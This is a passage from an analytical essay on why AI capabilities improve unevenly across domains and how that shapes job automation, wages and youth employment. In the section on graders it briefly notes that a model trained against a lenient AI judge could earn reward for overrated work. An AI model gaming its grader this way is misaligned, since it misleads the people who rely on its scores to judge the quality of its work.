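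Some tasks depend on physical processes, such as cell growth, that more computing power does not speed up. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to keep improving faster at some tasks than at others. The slow progress of Tesla's driving system fits that prediction, but it is only one case, and driving differs from office work in other ways. There is no comparable trend for laboratory work.

### Whether training on checkable tasks improves other work

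These causes would matter less if models could apply skills from one domain in another, and some skills do carry over between kinds of checkable task. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic problems improved models' results in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the models remained poor at the games.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 reasoning models that were strong at mathematics. Some had carried their gains over to other tasks, including conversation and following instructions, while others had not. The models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so the comparison can't show why only some of them improved at other tasks.

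Yin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, with the same method and number of prompts, and changed only the prompts themselves and the source of the reward. For some copies, a program or a small model compared the final answer with the correct one. For others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The conversation score below is the share of comparisons the model won on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

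| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

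Training on mathematics improved conversation nearly half as much as training on chat did. Training on more questions with checkable answers did not make up the difference. Another model, trained on 46 times as many, reached only 30.3%. Skills transferred much better from chat to mathematics, where the model trained only on chat almost matched the one trained on mathematics. The mathematics model did slightly better on the hardest contest problems, at 14.3% to 11.7%.

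The experiment suggests that training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks only up to a point, and that closing the remaining gap depends on training for those tasks directly. It may overstate the transfer, because the starting model had little practice as an assistant and any training might have made its answers more useful. An AI judge also graded the conversations, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. However, the chat-trained model still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on a second conversation test after Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

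Conversation is also much easier to produce than a floor plan or a film, and frontier models are far larger than this one. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer as actively debated.

### Graders for work without a single right answer

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to other work by using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For a legal memo, the criteria might include citing the governing statute and answering the client's question. A grading model checks the memo against each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a reward for a correct answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Many professional tasks have parts that a grader can check, so there is no sharp line between checkable and uncheckable work.

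*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a system that uses web pages to draw up criteria for open-ended questions. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Even in mathematics, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Rubrics and AI judges have proved unreliable for visual work. The Remote Labor Index abandoned detailed checklists, and the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was too lenient with newer models. If a developer trained a model against such a judge, the model could earn rewards for work that the judge overrates, and its scores would then rise faster than the quality of its work.

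### Where developers direct their effort

Developers have less reason to work on a domain once their models have nearly mastered its tests. Further training could barely raise GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath, for example, but could raise its score on OpenAI's design test much more. Developers could also win new customers by improving their models in weak domains. If they shift effort to those domains, gaps should close, and AI should improve in many domains at similar average speeds but at different times. Mertens and colleagues found similar gains across job families, which fits this account, although those families differed mainly in the subject of a short text.

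For example, the recent GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained specifically for professional environments, improved far more on office workflows than on design. Design could also improve quickly if a developer concentrated on it, with enough examples and a grader that is hard to fool. Developers rarely publish how much they train on each kind of work, so outsiders can't yet tell whether design has lagged because it is hard to teach or because developers have put less effort into it.

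## What uneven progress means for automating occupations

Few jobs consist of one kind of task. The MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that radiologists talk to patients and manage staff as well as reading X-rays, and that plumbers estimate costs and order supplies. How soon AI can take over an occupation therefore depends on which domains its tasks belong to, how long they take, and whether AI can do some of them while a person does the rest.

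### An illustrative job

Suppose a job requires 8-hour tasks in coding, documents and computer use. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Domain | Current 50% horizon | Doublings needed to reach 8 hours | Wait if every domain doubles in 4 months | Wait if computer use doubles in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16 hours | 0 | None | None |
| Documents | 4 hours | 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
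| Computer use | 15 minutes | 5 | 20 months | 40 months |

After four months, computer use is the only part of the job that AI still cannot do. This remains true for another 16 months if all domains improve at the same rate, and for another 36 months if computer use improves half as fast. In both cases the coding horizon reaches 512 hours by month 20, but the gains in coding do not help AI do the rest of the job.

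A 50% horizon is also too low a standard for replacing a worker. If the job has three independent steps and AI succeeds at each half the time, it completes the whole job only one time in eight. With 90% success on each step, it completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. To reach 90% overall, it would need about 96.5% on each step. (If the same difficult projects cause failures in all three steps, the steps are not independent and the overall rate is higher than 73%, though never above 90%.)

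Higher reliability takes longest to reach in the domain where progress is slowest. At METR's software slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, going from 50% to 90% success on 8-hour tasks takes 3.7 more doublings. Computer use would reach 90% after about 35 months at the shared rate and 69 months at the slower one.

### Bottlenecks and chains of tasks

Some economic models assume that every task is necessary and the slowest one limits output, an arrangement economists call a Leontief structure. If AI agents write 60 new features a week but staff can review only 10, the company releases 10. Laboratories have a similar problem when AI adds to their backlogs of untested ideas.

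*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds the order of tasks to such a model. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only one of these steps, a person has to check the result before the work continues. If AI does several consecutive steps, which the paper calls a chain, a person checks only the last result.

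An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose fetching, analysis and drafting each take a person an hour, and checking each AI attempt at one of these tasks takes half an hour. AI succeeds 90% of the time at fetching and drafting but only 40% at analysis. After a failure, AI tries again and a person checks the new result.

| Who does the work | Average human time |
|---|---|
| A person does all three steps | 3 hours |
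| AI fetches and drafts, a person analyses | 2.1 hours |
| AI does all three steps as a chain | 1.5 hours |

If the analysis were the only step, the person should do it, because it takes them an hour, while checking AI's repeated attempts takes 1.25 hours on average. But giving all three steps to AI removes a check and takes the least human time. In this example, that becomes the best choice once AI's success rate at analysis passes about 29%, compared with 50% if the analysis stood alone. Employers may therefore automate a task early, even in a domain where AI lags, if it falls between tasks that AI does well. They gain less from automation if the tasks AI does well are scattered through the job, because each return to a person adds another check.

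The advantage of a chain depends on the assumption that checking its final result takes no longer than checking the last step alone. That assumption seems doubtful for work like the freelance floor plan, where one misplaced wall spoils the later drawings.

Still, data on how people use Claude fit the model. Demirer and colleagues found that AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance, and that people are more likely to give AI a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people use AI less in those where the suitable steps are scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

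In a related model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin everything. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe.

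In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this model to study what happens to the workers who remain. When a machine takes over one task, workers can spend more time on the others and do them better. Those tasks also become more valuable, because their quality now multiplies the machine's output. Workers' income can therefore rise while AI takes over part of their job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which average how much of an occupation's work AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. In the illustrative job, workers could benefit this way as long as computer use remained the bottleneck.

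Employers may also choose never to automate a task fully. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), each further gain in accuracy tends to cost disproportionately more, so it is often cheapest in the long run for AI to handle what it can do cheaply and for people to do the rest.

### Expert tasks and wages

A bottleneck does not guarantee higher pay, because many other people may be able to do the remaining work. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that wages depend on whether automation removes the tasks that require the most expertise or the least. They compare two occupations that computers changed greatly.

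| | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with harder problems, so fewer people qualified for the job and pay rose. For inventory clerks, it took over complex tracking and pricing and left mostly counting and stocking, so more people could do the job and pay fell. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving, where knowledge of local streets used to set drivers apart.

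The pattern holds across 303 American occupations. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, whatever expertise those tasks required.

The order in which tasks are automated can therefore affect whether wages in an occupation rise or fall. Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the judgment from warehouse work. Its robots may now remove the physical tasks, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones. The same tool can also affect colleagues differently. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe basic coding as a supporting task for senior engineers but the main expertise of junior ones, so they expect AI to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay.

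In the illustrative job, AI would take over the coding first and the computer use last. If coding was the hard part to learn, more people could do the remaining work and pay would probably fall. If computer use required years of experience with specialised engineering software, pay could rise instead. Predicting wages therefore requires knowing which skills are scarce, as well as how quickly AI improves in each domain.

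### Models with one level of AI capability

Some models treat AI as equally capable at every task it can do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses a single capability level that grows at a constant rate. AI can take over a task once that level passes the task's threshold, which is higher for tasks where people have a greater advantage.

This is close to the shared-rate hypothesis, so AI reaches tasks in a fixed order and no task falls further behind. The simplification is reasonable for Chen's purpose of studying how rapid automation might reduce wages and consumer demand across the economy. But it would be a poor way to find the bottleneck in a particular job, because it rules out domains improving at different speeds.

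In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) instead allow some tasks to have more data than others. When the economy needs all the tasks, more capital goes to those with little data, which helps them catch up. When one task can easily replace another, capital can go to tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stay limited to a few of them. Gaps between domains might therefore close in work that requires every part, such as a complete building design, and persist where customers can switch to a different product.

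Even when AI eventually takes over every task in this model, the final stage is slow because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law. With the simplest such curve, if people did half of all tasks in year 10, they would do a quarter in year 20 and an eighth in year 40.

### The order of automation and retraining

If all domains improve at the same rate, researchers can use current horizons and the length of each job's tasks to predict the order in which AI will become able to do whole jobs. For each job, they need to find the task that requires the most further doublings. With the horizons in the illustration, a job that needs 128-hour coding tasks and a job that needs 2-hour computer-use tasks are both three doublings away. If horizons in both domains double every four months, AI will reach both jobs in a year.

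If the horizon for computer use doubles only every eight months, AI reaches the second job a year after the first, and a ranking of occupations based only on today's horizons would be wrong. The ranking could also reverse the other way if a developer found how to improve AI quickly in a domain that had lagged.

The value of retraining is similarly uncertain. Suppose a worker spends a year learning computer-use skills, starting when the illustration begins. The table shows how long the worker could then use those skills before AI's 50% horizon reached the 8-hour tasks.

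| Doubling time in computer use | AI reaches 8 hours after | Time left after a one-year course |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | None |
| 4 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 40 months | 28 months |

The skills would still have some value on that date, since AI would still fail half the time. But a worker or government choosing a course needs to know how fast AI is improving in the new domain, as well as how poorly it performs there today. If AI improves at the same rate in both domains, changing occupations offers little protection when the move takes longer than the lag between them.

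If AI keeps improving faster at work that a program can check than at other work, a programmer who moved into automated data analysis would gain little protection from automation. Moving into work that depends on physical experiments might offer protection that grows over time, but it would require more retraining.

Retraining programmes that select workers by their exposure to AI alone can target the wrong people. Autor and Thompson warn that governments might retrain workers whose wages AI is about to raise. They also note that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those who lost work. For example, few displaced factory workers became programmers.

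Workers may get little warning even where AI improves as gradually as it did in the text survey by Mertens and colleagues. If AI can already do all but one of a job's tasks, the job can change abruptly when AI becomes good enough at the last one.

### AI use and employment so far

In American surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, the share of workers using generative AI at work averaged 45% across 143 occupations and ranged from 5% to 87%. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) compared these figures with estimates of what AI could do. They had three language models rate 99,157 pieces of work from O\*NET at four stages of AI development, from before chatbots to agents.

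The average occupation's exposure rose from about 12 to 45 on a 100-point scale. The increase in exposure accounts for about half the variation in AI use, but there are large exceptions.

| Occupation | Rise in exposure, in points | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 64.7 | 81% |
| Software developers | 57.1 | 79% |
| Web developers | 56.1 | 43% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.4 | 11% |
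| Dining-room attendants and similar workers | 8.6 | 35% |

Some of the gaps may be due to chance, because the surveys required only 20 respondents per occupation. Also, the exposure scores are language models' judgments rather than results from tests of the work.

Employment has changed most among young people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. According to its June update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 12% in exposed occupations (3.8% a year) between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2026, and grew by about 7% in the least exposed (2.0% a year). Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

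How people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell or grew less in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Stanford researchers found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work with it.

Dominski and colleagues, using a nationally representative household survey, also found that the number of workers under 30 fell in occupations more exposed to AI. From early 2023 to early 2026, it fell by about 8% for every 12 points of additional exposure, roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. Total employment did not differ significantly with exposure. The drop came mostly from office and customer-service work, not from the technical occupations where AI had improved most. In Stanford's data, employment of young software developers fell too, but that study covered a narrower age group and followed a fixed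 set of firms, which leaves out jobs at new companies.

Other causes remain possible. Stanford cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no link to whether firms encouraged AI use, and another study that attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for remote work, at least half of the decline remained.

These results only partly match the expertise theory. Autor and Thompson thought AI coding tools might increase the number of junior engineers while lowering their pay, but Stanford researchers found fewer young developers. The change in exposed occupations as a whole looks more like what happened to accounting clerks. Dominski and colleagues found fewer young workers without degrees and more college graduates aged 30 to 49 in full-time jobs.

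The employment data also can't show whether AI improves faster in some domains than in others. An exposure score averages over an occupation's tasks, so two occupations with the same score may have very different bottlenecks.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026) in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

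One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many companies also used fewer contractors, especially offshore ones. American employment figures would not include those offshore losses. The researchers chose companies for variety, and all were Anthropic's customers, so the two-thirds figure may not apply to other employers.

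Chen's model predicts this pattern. Companies can respond to AI by laying people off, paying them less or not creating new positions, and Chen expects them to hold back on new positions first. That response is also the hardest to measure, because nobody records a job that a company decided not to advertise.

### Why adoption differs from capability

A company can have capable agents but too few people to direct and check them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input.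 Anthropic has better access to AI than almost any other employer, so poor access can't explain this bottleneck.

Other companies found that they had to reorganise work before they benefited from AI. Faisal reports that some moved staff to code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions, which had to keep up with much faster coding. Others gave one person responsibility for a whole workflow. These changes take time, and some experts resisted them, including people whose knowledge the company needed to make the new system work.

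Rules can also keep people in a job that AI could partly do. Autor and Thompson expect AI diagnosis to let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors, but only if regulators allow it, and they expect medical associations to object. Chen lists liability and the cost of connecting AI to a company's existing systems as further obstacles.

Companies can also adopt AI in ways that cause problems later. Neely describes one that decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases with AI. Junior analysts learn which results to question by writing and defending such queries. The company saves their salaries now but may have trouble finding experienced analysts in a few years. Autor and Thompson suggest that apprenticeships, or training like medical residencies, could replace some of the lost experience.

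AI adoption may rise less smoothly than AI capability. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change little until having it do a longer chain of steps becomes cheaper than the existing arrangement. The company then hands several steps to AI at once. A year of flat AI use in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped improving at that occupation's tasks.
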